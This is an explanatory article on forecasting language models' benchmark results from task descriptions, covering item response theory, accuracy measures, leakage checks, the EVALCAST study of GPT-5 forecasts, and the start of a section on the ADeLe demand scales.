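# Can language models predict how other models will do on unseen tasks?

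## What it means to predict a model's results on tasks it has not attempted

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run language models on benchmarks to compare them and to track progress across generations. These runs cost money, especially when the model works as an agent. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, prompts and memory and lets it take many steps. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, costs $350 to $500 on average.

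Suppose a team has drafted a hundred tasks for a new benchmark and has no results on them. The team wants to know roughly how a given model will score, because a benchmark that every model passes or every model fails cannot distinguish between models. The team could find out by running agents on the tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) calculates that ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks, at 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, would use about 100 million input tokens. Having a language model read each task and reason about it would use about four million. In this second method, one language model, the judge, estimates from the text of the tasks how another model or agent, the target, will do.

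### Difficulty, ability and the Rasch model

Such an estimate combines two judgements. One concerns the tasks, and how hard they are compared with tasks on which results already exist. The other concerns the target, and how able it is, going by those existing results. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical methods from educational testing, puts both on one scale. Its simplest member is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

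P(success) = σ(θ − β)

Here θ (theta) is the target's ability, β (beta) is the task's difficulty, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When θ equals β, the target succeeds half the time. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits. A logit is a unit of the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A target whose ability is one logit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two logits and 95% at three. Predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. Anyone who fits the model therefore has to fix the scale's zero point, which Krsteski and Meyer do by setting the average ability to zero.

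Take a target that solves 70% of a known set of tasks. Its odds are 7 to 3, and the logarithm of 7/3 is 0.85, so the target stands 0.85 logits above the set. The judge reads the new tasks and rates them 1.5 logits harder than the old ones. The difference is now 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, and σ(−0.65) is 0.34, which gives a prediction of 34%. But if the new tasks are really 2.5 logits harder, the target will score 16%, and if they are only 0.5 logits harder it will score 59%. An error of one logit in either direction leaves a range of 43 points. (Near the ends of the scale the same error matters less: it turns 95% into 88% or 98%.)

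This example treats all the tasks in a set as equally hard, but real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which changes the predicted score. Suppose half the tasks in a set lie two logits below the target's ability and half lie two logits above it, so that the target scores 50%. If every task becomes 1.5 logits harder, the score falls to 33%, whereas on a uniform set it would fall from 50% to 18%. A careful forecaster therefore applies the formula to each task and averages the probabilities.

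Researchers get a number from the judge in several ways. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, have the judge predict the score directly from a written description, without estimating difficulty. Ge and colleagues have the judge grade each task on a rubric, then fit β to the grades. Others ask the judge how long a skilled person would need for the task, which ties difficulty to a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate.

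Describing each target by a single ability is a strong simplification, because it implies that the same tasks are hard for every target. It fits scores on capability benchmarks fairly well. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In blocks of that table with no missing scores, one number per model accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation between models. Adding a second number, which roughly separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search, raised the share above 90% in every block. The simplification fits safety benchmarks less well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three abilities to account for 77% of the variation. Some of these benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful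 requests, and one rewards it for answering harmless ones. The two kinds of score were negatively correlated, so a single ability cannot describe both.

### How far the prediction has to reach

Researchers test a predictor on held-out tasks or benchmarks, meaning ones whose results they did not use to build it. The difficulty of the test depends on what they hold out.

| What is new | Example | What the predictor can still use |
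|---|---|---|
| Questions | Fifty more bug fixes for a benchmark that already has several hundred | Many targets' results on very similar tasks |
| Task type | Making code run faster, when all the known tasks are bug fixes | Results on related work, general signs of difficulty |
| Benchmark | A complete set from another team, with its own environment and grading | The text of the tasks, and abilities measured elsewhere |
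| Target | A model released last week | Known or judged difficulties, perhaps a few scores |
| Future target | A model that nobody has trained yet | The trend in earlier models' abilities |

A predictor's results on new questions from familiar benchmarks are a poor guide to how it will do on a new benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer measured the drop between the two. They fitted difficulties for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and trained a regression to predict them from features available before any run. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.399 when the regression had seen other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.225 when it had not. The length of the task text alone gave 0.086 and 0.101, so the regression's lead over text length shrank by more than half on unfamiliar benchmarks. When they tried other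 regression methods, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) came first on known benchmarks, at 0.475, and last on held-out ones, at 0.130.

Predicting a new result is much harder when nobody has run the model on any task. Ge and colleagues estimate one ability for each language model and one for each scaffold in their data, so they can predict results for a new pairing of the two. They have no estimate for a model absent from the data, so they exclude agents that use one from the test. A few scores from the model remove most of this difficulty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, each from a table of scores that predated the model. Given five of the new model's scores, their method estimated the others with a median error of 4.83 points, hardly worse than its usual error.

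Nobody can run a future target model, so its ability has to be forecast. Estimates of task difficulty are also less reliable for future models. Rivera and colleagues caution that they calibrated their test items on one particular group of models, and that future models will need their own calibration. Tasks that were hard for this year's models may have been hard for reasons that don't apply to next year's.

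### Measures of accuracy

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Suppose a target model attempts four tasks. It solves two, to which the predictor had given success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and fails two, to which the predictor had given 0.5 and 0.1. The success has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four probabilities would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

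Pairwise accuracy also concerns order, in this case the order of tasks or whole benchmarks by difficulty. It is the share of pairs that the predictor orders correctly. If the true order of three tasks is A, B, C and the predictor gives A, C, B, it gets two of the three pairs right.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and actual scores. Predictions of 34, 60 and 80 against actual scores of 45, 50 and 74 are off by 11, 10 and 6 points, so the MAE is 9 points.

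A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the target solves about 30% of the tasks given a 30% chance. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group predictions by stated probability, measure the gap between the predicted and actual success rates in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a predictor gives 80% to fifty tasks, of which the target solves 35, and 30% to another fifty, of which it solves 18. The gaps are 10 and 6 points, so the ECE is 8 points. A predictor that gives every task the target's overall success rate is well calibrated but useless for telling one task from another. A confidence rating can also be useful without being calibrated. Park and colleagues had their judges attach a confidence to each forecast and found smaller errors where confidence was higher, but they do not treat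 this as proof that the confidence figures were calibrated.

These numbers mean little without a baseline and an upper limit to compare them with. The baseline is a simple predictor that any serious method should beat. For held-out tasks, Ge and colleagues use each agent's average success rate on the other tasks. Park and colleagues use the mean of all the scores in the test set, which is a demanding baseline because nobody could know that mean in advance. The upper limit comes from an oracle, a predictor fitted with the held-out results included. Even the oracle is usually imperfect, because one number per task and one per target cannot reproduce every success and failure.

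Krsteski and Meyer show how badly AUROC misleads a reader who has only 0.5 and 1 for comparison. They scored four sets of difficulties on the same outcomes, using abilities from the fitted Rasch model each time:

| Difficulties used | AUROC | Pairwise accuracy within a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on all results (oracle) | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| The benchmark's average for each of its tasks | 0.806 | 0.000 |
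| One constant for every task | 0.715 | 0.000 |
| Difficulties shuffled among tasks | 0.610 | 0.500 |

The constant contains no information about any task, yet it reaches an AUROC of 0.715 because the data pool many agents. A randomly chosen success more often comes from a strong agent and a randomly chosen failure from a weak one, so the agents' abilities alone are enough to order many pairs correctly. With a single target, the same constant would produce only ties and an AUROC of 0.5. (Its pairwise accuracy is zero because ties count as misses.) On these data, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.80 would have done no better than one that used only the benchmark each task came from.

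### Good rankings, wrong scores

A judge can get every difference in difficulty between tasks right and still rate them all too easy or too hard. If the target's true chances on three tasks are 73%, 50% and 27%, a judge that rates each task one logit too hard will predict 50%, 27% and 12%. Its pairwise accuracy is perfect, but its MAE is 20 points. Conversely, predictions of 50%, 51% and 52% against results of 52%, 51% and 50% have an MAE of just over one point but put every pair in the wrong order.

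Which failure matters depends on what the team wants. It needs only the ranking to choose the harder half of its candidate tasks, but to announce that a target will score about 34%, it needs the level of the whole set, which is harder to predict. Krsteski and Meyer's predictor does not estimate that level. They train it on each task's position relative to the rest of its benchmark so that it cannot score well by recognising the benchmark.

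*Messier* (2026), which presents the corpus behind their data, reports a regression that predicted raw difficulty from full task descriptions with a fit of 0.508. A baseline that gave each task the average difficulty of its benchmark reached 0.465, so most of what the regression could predict about raw difficulty was the benchmark's average, which a team with a draft and no results does not have. The descriptions did carry information about differences within a benchmark, where the regression reached 0.298 and the baseline −0.081.

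### What the judge and the target have already seen

Leakage occurs when the judge has seen the results it is supposed to predict. If researchers ask a recent model to predict how GPT-4 did on a benchmark from 2023, the answer may be in dozens of papers in its training data, and an accurate reply may come from memory. The judge may also find the results through web search. Park and colleagues let GPT-5 use its built-in web search while it made forecasts, and an audit found that about 70% of the papers containing the results had become identifiable, so they replaced the search tool with one that excludes those papers. The other usual precautions are to remove names and figures from the descriptions and to test on results that appeared after the judge's training data ended.

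Near-duplicate rows in a score table cause a similar problem, even when no judge is involved. A table may list the same model twice, at two reasoning-effort settings, so a predictor can almost copy the scores for a held-out row from the other row. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore kept only one setting per model.

The target model may also have met a task or its solution in training, which researchers call contamination. This makes the task easier for reasons that its text does not reveal. A faulty test makes a simple task look hard. Fitted difficulty reflects both effects, and Krsteski and Meyer propose using the gap between fitted and predicted difficulty to find such tasks. They tested this on two SWE-bench Verified tasks that an OpenAI audit had discussed. One lacked information that the solver needed, and agents found it 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. The other was contaminated,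 and agents found it 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. Both gaps are in the expected direction, but with only two tasks this would happen by chance one time in four.

### Score tables and trial runs

Two related methods also reduce the number of evaluation runs, but both need results that the team in the opening example does not have. Score-table completion uses the known scores in a table of models and benchmarks to estimate the missing ones. A small trial run tests the target model on a few of a benchmark's tasks and extrapolates to the rest. A judge that works from the text of the tasks needs no results from any model on the new benchmark.

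Matrix completion works well when a benchmark already has some results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, even though only 23.3% of the cells in their table hold a score. It converts percentages to logits and describes each model by an overall level and two further numbers. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies completion to models that handle both images and text, and uses the uncertainty of each estimate to decide which evaluation to run next. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses a general-purpose completion network to predict a model's scores from up to fifteen of its other scores. All three methods need the benchmark to have some scores already, and a draft benchmark has none. Zeng and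 Papailiopoulos dropped every benchmark with scores from fewer than eight models.

Trial runs can be very short if the tester picks the questions well. Rivera and colleagues used adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on the answers so far. On several of their benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way were enough to estimate the full score, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. This method requires knowing each question's difficulty beforehand, which again requires results from other models.

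A prediction can also serve as a first estimate of a model's ability, to be refined as the model attempts tasks. Ge and colleagues predicted the ability of 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified from how the same language models and scaffolds had done in other pairings. Before any run, the average error was 0.79 logits, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a predicted 31% or 69%. An estimate that started from almost no assumption about ability needed results from about ten randomly chosen tasks to become as accurate. By about forty tasks, the choice of starting point no longer mattered.

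## Forecasting benchmark scores from a written description

Researchers were predicting scores without running experiments before language models could act as judges. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) fitted regressions that predicted an experiment's score from its settings. Across nine language-processing tasks, the regressions beat simple baselines and human experts, and they gave useful predictions even for unfamiliar languages. According to Park and colleagues, however, the regressions could not handle a new task. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues predicted accuracy on new tasks. Their method needed the task's questions and the target model's confidence in its answers, but not an answer key.

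Nadkarni, Wang and Smith (2024), in *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction*, trained a separate model to estimate the score that an instruction-following system would get on a task. At prediction time, this model had access only to the system's inputs and outputs. They tried several predictors on open and closed systems, and varied model size, the number of training tasks and the prompt format. They found third-party prediction very challenging, and thought that much work remained before a predictor could warn users of a system's limits.

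Park and colleagues get better results from less information, using a much stronger judge. Their judge receives the target's name, the metric and a written description of the experiment. It sees none of the benchmark's questions or results, and it isn't trained on the forecasting task. The dataset is called PRECOG in the September 2025 and February 2026 versions of the paper and EVALCAST in the current one. Some figures also differ between versions, usually by a few tenths of a point.

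### From published tables to anonymous descriptions

EVALCAST contains 2,290 pairs, each made up of a description of an experiment and the score it produced. Park and colleagues collected them from 1,519 arXiv papers, starting from LLMEvalDB, a database of results from the tables of such papers. They kept results for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o on text-only tasks with metrics that run from 0 to 100. The seven metrics are accuracy, exact match, precision, recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall), and BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much a model's text overlaps with a reference text. The researchers left out overall scores on large collections such as MMLU, so a typical pair concerns one dataset or part of one.

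Many results depend on two papers, one that introduced the dataset and another that later ran GPT-4 on it. GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of the main judge, read the paper that reported the result and inferred which paper had introduced the dataset. The software then downloaded that paper and checked that it mentioned the dataset by name. GPT-5-mini wrote a description under fixed headings: the task, how the data were collected, the evaluation, characteristics that affect difficulty, the subset, the prompting strategy and any other settings. The description left out dataset names, numerical results and summary statistics. The software discarded records whose papers did not cover the experiment. In 1,053 of the remaining records, the paper that reported the score had also introduced the dataset, while in the other 1,237 the dataset came from a different paper.

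One of the descriptions concerns a planning task, with GPT-4 as the target. GPT-4 receives a how-to guide from the web and a list of object types, predicates and action names. For each action, it must write the parameters, the conditions that must hold beforehand and the effects in a formal planning language. It may not add or rename actions. The metric is the share of actions that match an expert's version in meaning, even if variable names differ. GPT-4 gets a direct instruction without worked examples, and its input is limited to about ten thousand tokens. Under its difficulty heading, the description lists the wide range of topics, the need to infer facts that the guide leaves out, and the precision required by an uncommon formal language. The judge has to predict a single score from this description, and the actual score was 15.9.

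Human annotators audited a sample of the descriptions, 30 in the February 2026 version and 60 in the current one. They found no dataset names or performance figures in the 30, but with a sample that small, up to 9.5% of all the descriptions could still contain them (at 95% confidence). They also rated these 30 descriptions 4.61 out of 5 for how completely they filled the headings and 4.87 for how well the source papers supported them.

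The audit also defined anonymity narrowly, covering dataset names, subset names and performance figures but not method names. Park and colleagues print five randomly chosen descriptions, and one of them, about question answering over a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them), includes the method's name, EffiQA. A judge trained on the EffiQA paper could recall the result from that name alone.

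A less visible problem is that GPT-5-mini could see the score while it chose which difficulties to mention in a description. Park and colleagues gave it the score to help it find the right entry in a table of results. The source papers also contain some hindsight, because researchers who have watched GPT-4 fail at a task are likely to describe it as demanding. A team with a draft benchmark and no results cannot write a description with this hindsight. It is unclear how much the hindsight helps the judge, but people who read the same descriptions did not forecast well, which suggests that it does not help a great deal.

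### The size of the errors

Park and colleagues mainly used GPT-5 to make the predictions. They compared it with open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and with two regressions on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One regression averaged the scores of the most similar descriptions, and the other combined many small decision trees. Both regressions learned from nine tenths of the records and predicted the remaining tenth, in rotation, while the language models had none of the dataset's results to learn from. The table reports Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions and scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

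| Predictor | MAE, 2023–2024 | Correlation, 2023–2024 | MAE, 2025 | Correlation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | 21.4 | – | 23.0 | – |
| Embeddings, similar descriptions | 19.9 | 0.30 | 21.2 | 0.22 |
| Embeddings, decision trees | 20.3 | 0.30 | 21.4 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.4 | 0.44 | 19.5 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 22.9 | 0.37 | 22.5 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 0.40 | 19.6 | 0.41 |
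| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 15.0 | 0.68 | 15.5 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 0.69 | 14.8 | 0.62 |

GPT-5's error is about a third smaller than the baseline's in both periods. (The February 2026 version gives 14.6 for 2025.) The other predictors do little or no better than the baseline. Newer embedding models did not help much either, with errors of 20.8 to 21.6 points on the 2025 results. Park and colleagues suspect that one list of numbers cannot hold enough detail about a target and its task. Another likely reason is that the regressions used only the other records in the dataset, whereas GPT-5 was presumably trained on a lot of text about what GPT-4 can and cannot do.

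Extended reasoning added less than a point to GPT-5's accuracy and about three points to Qwen3-32B's. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning still beat every other model by a wide margin, so most of its advantage must come from something other than extended reasoning, most likely knowledge of the targets.

Part of GPT-5's lead over the overall mean comes from information about which metric is used. BLEU scores and accuracies occupy different ranges, so predicting each metric's average would already be more accurate than predicting one average for all results. GPT-5 usually beat this stricter baseline when Park and colleagues tested it in an earlier version of their paper. On ROUGE and precision, the actual scores vary so little that a small error shows little skill, and the language models sometimes did worse than the metric's average.

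GPT-5's error on the 2025 results varied little with the kind of task. It was 14.5 points for knowledge tasks, 15.0 for mathematics, 15.1 for coding and 15.8 for safety. The error was lower for multilingual tasks, at 12.0, but there were only 60 of them. The correlations are harder to interpret, because Park and colleagues report 0.62 for the 2025 results as a whole but between 0.66 and 0.78 for every subset they examine. This can happen when subsets have different averages, but here it happens under four separate ways of dividing the data, which suggests that the figures come from different runs.

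Park and colleagues present the forecasts, which cost about one cent and take about two minutes each, as a first screen rather than a replacement for evaluation. They consider the forecasts too coarse to separate 73.2% from 74.0%, but good enough to separate a weak result of 40% to 50% from one near 80%. A rough calculation largely supports this. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, an MAE of 14.8 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18.5. If the target would score 45% on one benchmark and 80% on another, about one forecast in six would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. That is good enough for deciding which of several drafts to pilot first, but a team would be unwise to abandon a draft because of one forecast.

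### Three checks for leakage

Park and colleagues first split the data by date. The 1,523 results from 2025 come from papers that appeared after the judges' training data ended, while the 767 from 2023 and 2024 may have been in that data. If GPT-5 had been relying on memorised scores, its error should have risen on the 2025 results. It rose by only 0.1 points. The baseline's error rose by 1.6 points because the later scores were more spread out, and GPT-5 remained more accurate than the baseline. This is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, though GPT-5's lower correlation for 2025 is slight evidence for memorisation.

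A new result may come from an existing dataset. In 974 of the 1,523 records from 2025, the dataset came from a different paper, often an older one. GPT-5 may have been trained on GPT-4's results on such a dataset under another prompt, which would make the forecast much easier. Park and colleagues concede that a 2025 paper may also reprint a GPT-4 score from an earlier one. The other 549 records, in which the paper with the score also introduced the dataset, give a cleaner test. On these, GPT-5's error was 15.1 points and the correlation was 0.67, compared with 14.7 points and 0.69 on the established datasets. These similar figures are probably the best evidence in the dataset that the method works on unfamiliar benchmarks.

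They next tested the effect of search. The tool that replaced GPT-5's leaky built-in web search searches arXiv, accepts up to four queries per forecast, returns at most two papers per query and blocks the papers that the record came from. An earlier version of this tool reduced GPT-5's error from 14.7 to 14.0 points but raised Qwen3-32B's from 19.6 to 20.8. GPT-5 made about three searches per forecast, and Qwen3-32B made fewer than one. A language model rated most of the retrieved papers only moderately relevant. The tool can still return other papers that quote the same score, which could explain some of GPT-5's small gain.

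For the strictest check, the researchers collected new papers from arXiv between 5 and 23 September 2025 and had GPT-5 forecast their results before search engines had indexed them. The 52 papers yielded 79 results, including some for other models in the GPT family. Web search was safer here because the papers were not yet indexed, so the researchers allowed it but discarded any forecast for which GPT-5 had opened the paper in question. The error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it (14.0 in earlier versions). Predicting the mean of the 79 scores every time gave an error of 25.5.

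The correlation with search was 0.78, compared with 0.62 on the main 2025 data, but the errors were about the same size. The new scores were more spread out, and errors of a given size lower the correlation less when the scores differ more. The 79 results are also too few to tell whether search helped. The check does show that GPT-5 forecasts about equally well when it cannot have seen the scores.

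As a playful addition, Park and colleagues had GPT-5 forecast a result from their own paper before the paper was public. GPT-5 predicted that its error would be 16.0 points, and the actual error was 14.7.

These checks cover scores that reach the judge through training or search, but not hints about the scores in the descriptions. The September papers went through the same extraction process as the rest, so GPT-5-mini presumably had access to the score when it described them too. A test could rule out such hints by having someone write each description before the experiment is run, or at least without knowing the result.

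### People on the same task

In the human pilot, seven people working in natural language processing and machine learning forecast 140 of the accuracy results, 20 each, from the descriptions that the judge received. The current version of the paper describes the forecasters as PhD students, and an earlier one as six graduate students and a professor. They had two to three minutes for each forecast, wrote a short rationale, and could not look anything up.

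| Forecaster | MAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 140 scores | 21.7 | – |
| People | 19.6 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 13.6 | 0.69 |

The people did only slightly better than the mean. GPT-5's lead over them is large, and the time limit does not obviously explain it, since GPT-5 averaged about 132 seconds per forecast. Still, the pilot sets a low standard for human forecasting. Only one person forecast each result, so individual errors could not cancel out as they do when forecasters pool their estimates. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that training might improve human forecasts. A benchmark team would learn more from a comparison with people who have built benchmarks, can consult the literature and have received feedback on earlier forecasts.

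The pilot also suggests that GPT-5-mini's choice of words did not make the scores obvious to people, since their forecasts reached a correlation of 0.40. GPT-5 may still be better at reading hints in the descriptions, perhaps because a closely related model wrote them.

### Whether order is easier than score

Park and colleagues also tested how well judges predict the order of results in matched settings, where the judge compares results on subsets of the same dataset. Pairwise accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across judges.

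Predicting which of two scores is higher is hard to compare with predicting the scores themselves, because the first is measured as a percentage of pairs and the second as an error in points. The correlations allow a rough comparison. If predictions and scores follow a joint normal distribution, GPT-5's correlation of 0.62 means that it orders about 71% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, and Qwen3-32B's 0.41 for 2025 means about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. By this estimate, GPT-5 would misorder more than a quarter of pairs from unrelated datasets, so predicting order is not easy in general.

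Comparing subsets of one dataset is a special case, because many of the judge's mistakes affect both forecasts equally. If it underestimates how well GPT-4o handles word puzzles, it will underestimate its scores on both the easy ones and the hard ones, which leaves their order unchanged. If two subsets differ by 10 points and each forecast's error has the standard deviation of 18.5 points estimated above, the judge would order them correctly 65% of the time with independent errors. If four fifths of the error variance came from mistakes that affect both subsets, it would do so 80% of the time, even though the individual forecasts would be no more accurate.

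Park and colleagues give an example with puzzles from a radio programme. Callers solve some of the puzzles live in a few seconds, and listeners get a week for the others. GPT-4o solved about 65% of the live puzzles and 6% of the weekly ones, and the judge predicted 68% and 14%. Both forecasts were too high, but the judge put the two sets in the right order. This was easy because the judge could read in the descriptions that the live puzzles are easier than the weekly ones, and that listeners may think about the weekly ones for days. A judge could order this pair correctly without knowing anything about GPT-4o.

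The matched pairs therefore support only the claim that a judge can often tell which of two versions of a benchmark will be harder for a familiar model. That is useful to a team still deciding on a design. The pairs do not test whether the judge can tell that a new benchmark is harder than another team's existing one, a comparison in which shared mistakes no longer cancel. They also do not test whether the judge can rank models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only targets, and both are older than the GPT-5 judge, whose training data could have included text about them. Of the two, the newer model was harder to forecast, with an error of 15.2 points for GPT-4o and 13.9 for GPT-4.

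### Changing the number of answer options

A forecast would be most useful to a benchmark designer if it responded correctly to changes in the design. Park and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5 to predict GPT-4o's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark in the style of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. They changed only the number of options in the description between predictions.

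| Answer options | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Accuracy if only lucky guesses changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | not measured | 73% |
| 10 | 70% | 72.6% | 70% |
| 15 | 65% | not measured | 69% |
| 20 | 62% | not measured | 68% |
| 25 | 60% | not measured | 68% |

The predictions correctly fall as the number of options increases, and the only prediction that can be checked is off by 2.6 points. Park and colleagues conclude that a designer could rule out five options as too easy, avoid 20 or more, and concentrate on 10 to 15.

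The test shows that the judge responds to the number of options, but not that it responds correctly, because only one of the five settings has an actual score. GPT-5 may have remembered that score, since MMLU-Pro dates from 2024. The last column of the table shows how large the error could be if GPT-4o knows two thirds of the answers and guesses the rest at random, which gives 70% with ten options. Cutting the options to five would then raise its accuracy by only about 3 points, whereas GPT-5 predicted a rise of 16.

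GPT-5's prediction could still be right. Extra wrong answers can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly, and removing them would then help by more than chance alone. Testing this would require running GPT-4o on the other versions. That would be easy for five options, because it only requires deleting wrong answers from existing questions.

### What the largest errors have in common

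Park and colleagues sorted the 100 largest errors by type. Three of the types are anchoring on chance, compounding errors and overgeneralised capability.

A judge that anchors on chance starts from the score a random guesser would get and stays too close to it. On a yes-or-no task, this pulls the forecast towards 50%, but a capable target model will usually score higher. The prompt may encourage this, because its sample rationale starts from a 20% baseline for five options and then adjusts for features of the experiment. Starting from a base rate is generally sensible, but the random-guess rate is a poor one for GPT-4. The average score of similar models on similar tasks would be better.

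On tasks with many steps, where a mistake at any point can spoil the result, a small error in estimating the target's accuracy per step can lead to a large error in the forecast. A target that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, finishes about 60% of the tasks, compared with about 35% at 90% accuracy per step. The judge also has to predict whether the target will notice and repair its mistakes, which a short description may not reveal.

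Overgeneralised capability means the judge credits the target with a skill because the target is good at something related. A judge could easily make this mistake on the planning task described earlier, because GPT-4 writes code well and a formal planning language looks much like code. But GPT-4's version matched the expert's for only 15.9% of actions.

Anchoring on chance tends to make forecasts too low, while overgeneralising a model's capabilities makes them too high. Adding a constant to every forecast would not fix both errors. A team would need to know which one the judge was making, and the written rationale may help identify it. For instance, a rationale that begins with the random-guess rate may point to anchoring.

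The 100 largest errors are atypical, and some may come from faulty descriptions rather than bad forecasts by the judge. GPT-5-mini read only the first 12 pages of each paper and ignored tables in appendices, so a description can omit a setting that changed the result. If a description covered the wrong experiment, a sound forecast would look badly wrong. Such faults would be more common among the largest errors than in the data as a whole.

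### What the judge's confidence adds

Each forecast had one of ten confidence labels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Park and colleagues raised the minimum confidence step by step and measured the error on the forecasts that remained. GPT-5's error fell from 14.8 points on all 2025 results to as low as 9.9 at high thresholds. The decline was steeper for 2023 and 2024, perhaps because GPT-5's training data contained more about experiments from those years. Among the 79 results from September 2025, the 23 forecasts with a label above even odds had an average error of 9.3 points, which implies an average of about 16 points for the other 56.

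The prompt doesn't define the event whose probability the labels seem to express. A forecast of 62% is almost certain to be wrong if it must match the score exactly, but it will often be right if it can be off by 20 points. Without a stated margin, nobody can check whether forecasts labeled "Likely" come true as often as they should. Asking the judge for a range that should contain the score 80% of the time would allow a proper test of calibration.

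The error may also be lower partly because the judge's most confident forecasts were for tasks whose scores hardly vary. A simple average would do well on those tasks too, so the 9.9-point error should be compared with the baseline's error on the same forecasts.

Even so, a team can use the labels to spend its money on pilots of the designs for which the judge's confidence is lowest. In the earlier example of a 45% benchmark and an 80% one, about one forecast in thirteen would fall on the wrong side of the line with an average error of 9.9 points, compared with one in six at 14.8 points.

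## Rating what each question demands, and matching it to a model's abilities

In the experiments of Park and colleagues, a single judge had to estimate how hard a benchmark was, how able GPT-4 was, and how the two would combine into a score. A forecaster can instead have the judge rate only the questions, measure the target model's abilities with test runs on other questions, and combine the two with a small statistical model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

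### Assessors before ADeLe

ADeLe's final step uses an assessor, a model trained to predict whether a target model will answer a given question correctly. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed proposed assessors in 2022. An assessor learns from the target's past successes and failures, together with some description of each question, often a text embedding. Users can then hold back questions that the target would probably get wrong, or send them to a different model.

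Training an assessor normally requires the target's results on many questions. In *100 Instances Is All You Need* (2024), Pacchiardi and colleagues needed fewer because they reused results from models that had already been tested. They ran each new target on a small reference set and included those results in the input to a single assessor trained for all targets. This worked about as well as a separate assessor for each target when the new questions resembled the old ones, but less well when they did not.

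Other assessors had the same weakness, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the assessors' input features, saying these are hard to interpret and extrapolate poorly. An embedding mostly reflects a text's topic and wording. If all the chemistry questions in the training data come from one very hard benchmark, the assessor will learn to associate chemical vocabulary with failure and will predict that the target model will fail an easy school chemistry quiz.

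A possible remedy is to describe each question by what makes it hard. In *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features* (2024), Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo tried this by having GPT-4 rate text on eleven features, including negation, vocabulary, references to time and space, and the amount of reasoning required. In one illustration, a question about a chess player's options gets 2 for reasoning and 0.2 for vocabulary, while a request to define "sesquipedalian" gets 0 for reasoning and 0.7 for vocabulary. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of models that got it wrong. For each task, they trained a random forest on three quarters of the questions and tested it on the rest.

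On tasks from MMLU, the forest explained 68% to 83% of the variation in difficulty, but on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, it did slightly worse than always predicting the average difficulty. The method may have failed there because most of the features describe language, while LSAT questions are hard largely because of their logic. Since Moros-Daval and colleagues fitted each task separately, their experiment does not show whether the ratings mean the same thing from one task to another, which a team with a new benchmark needs them to do.

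### Eighteen scales and one judge

ADeLe replaces the eleven features with 18 scales that should apply to any question in text form. It adds a nineteenth number, the chance that a guess would fail.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
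| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (3) | Atypicality; volume; unguessability |

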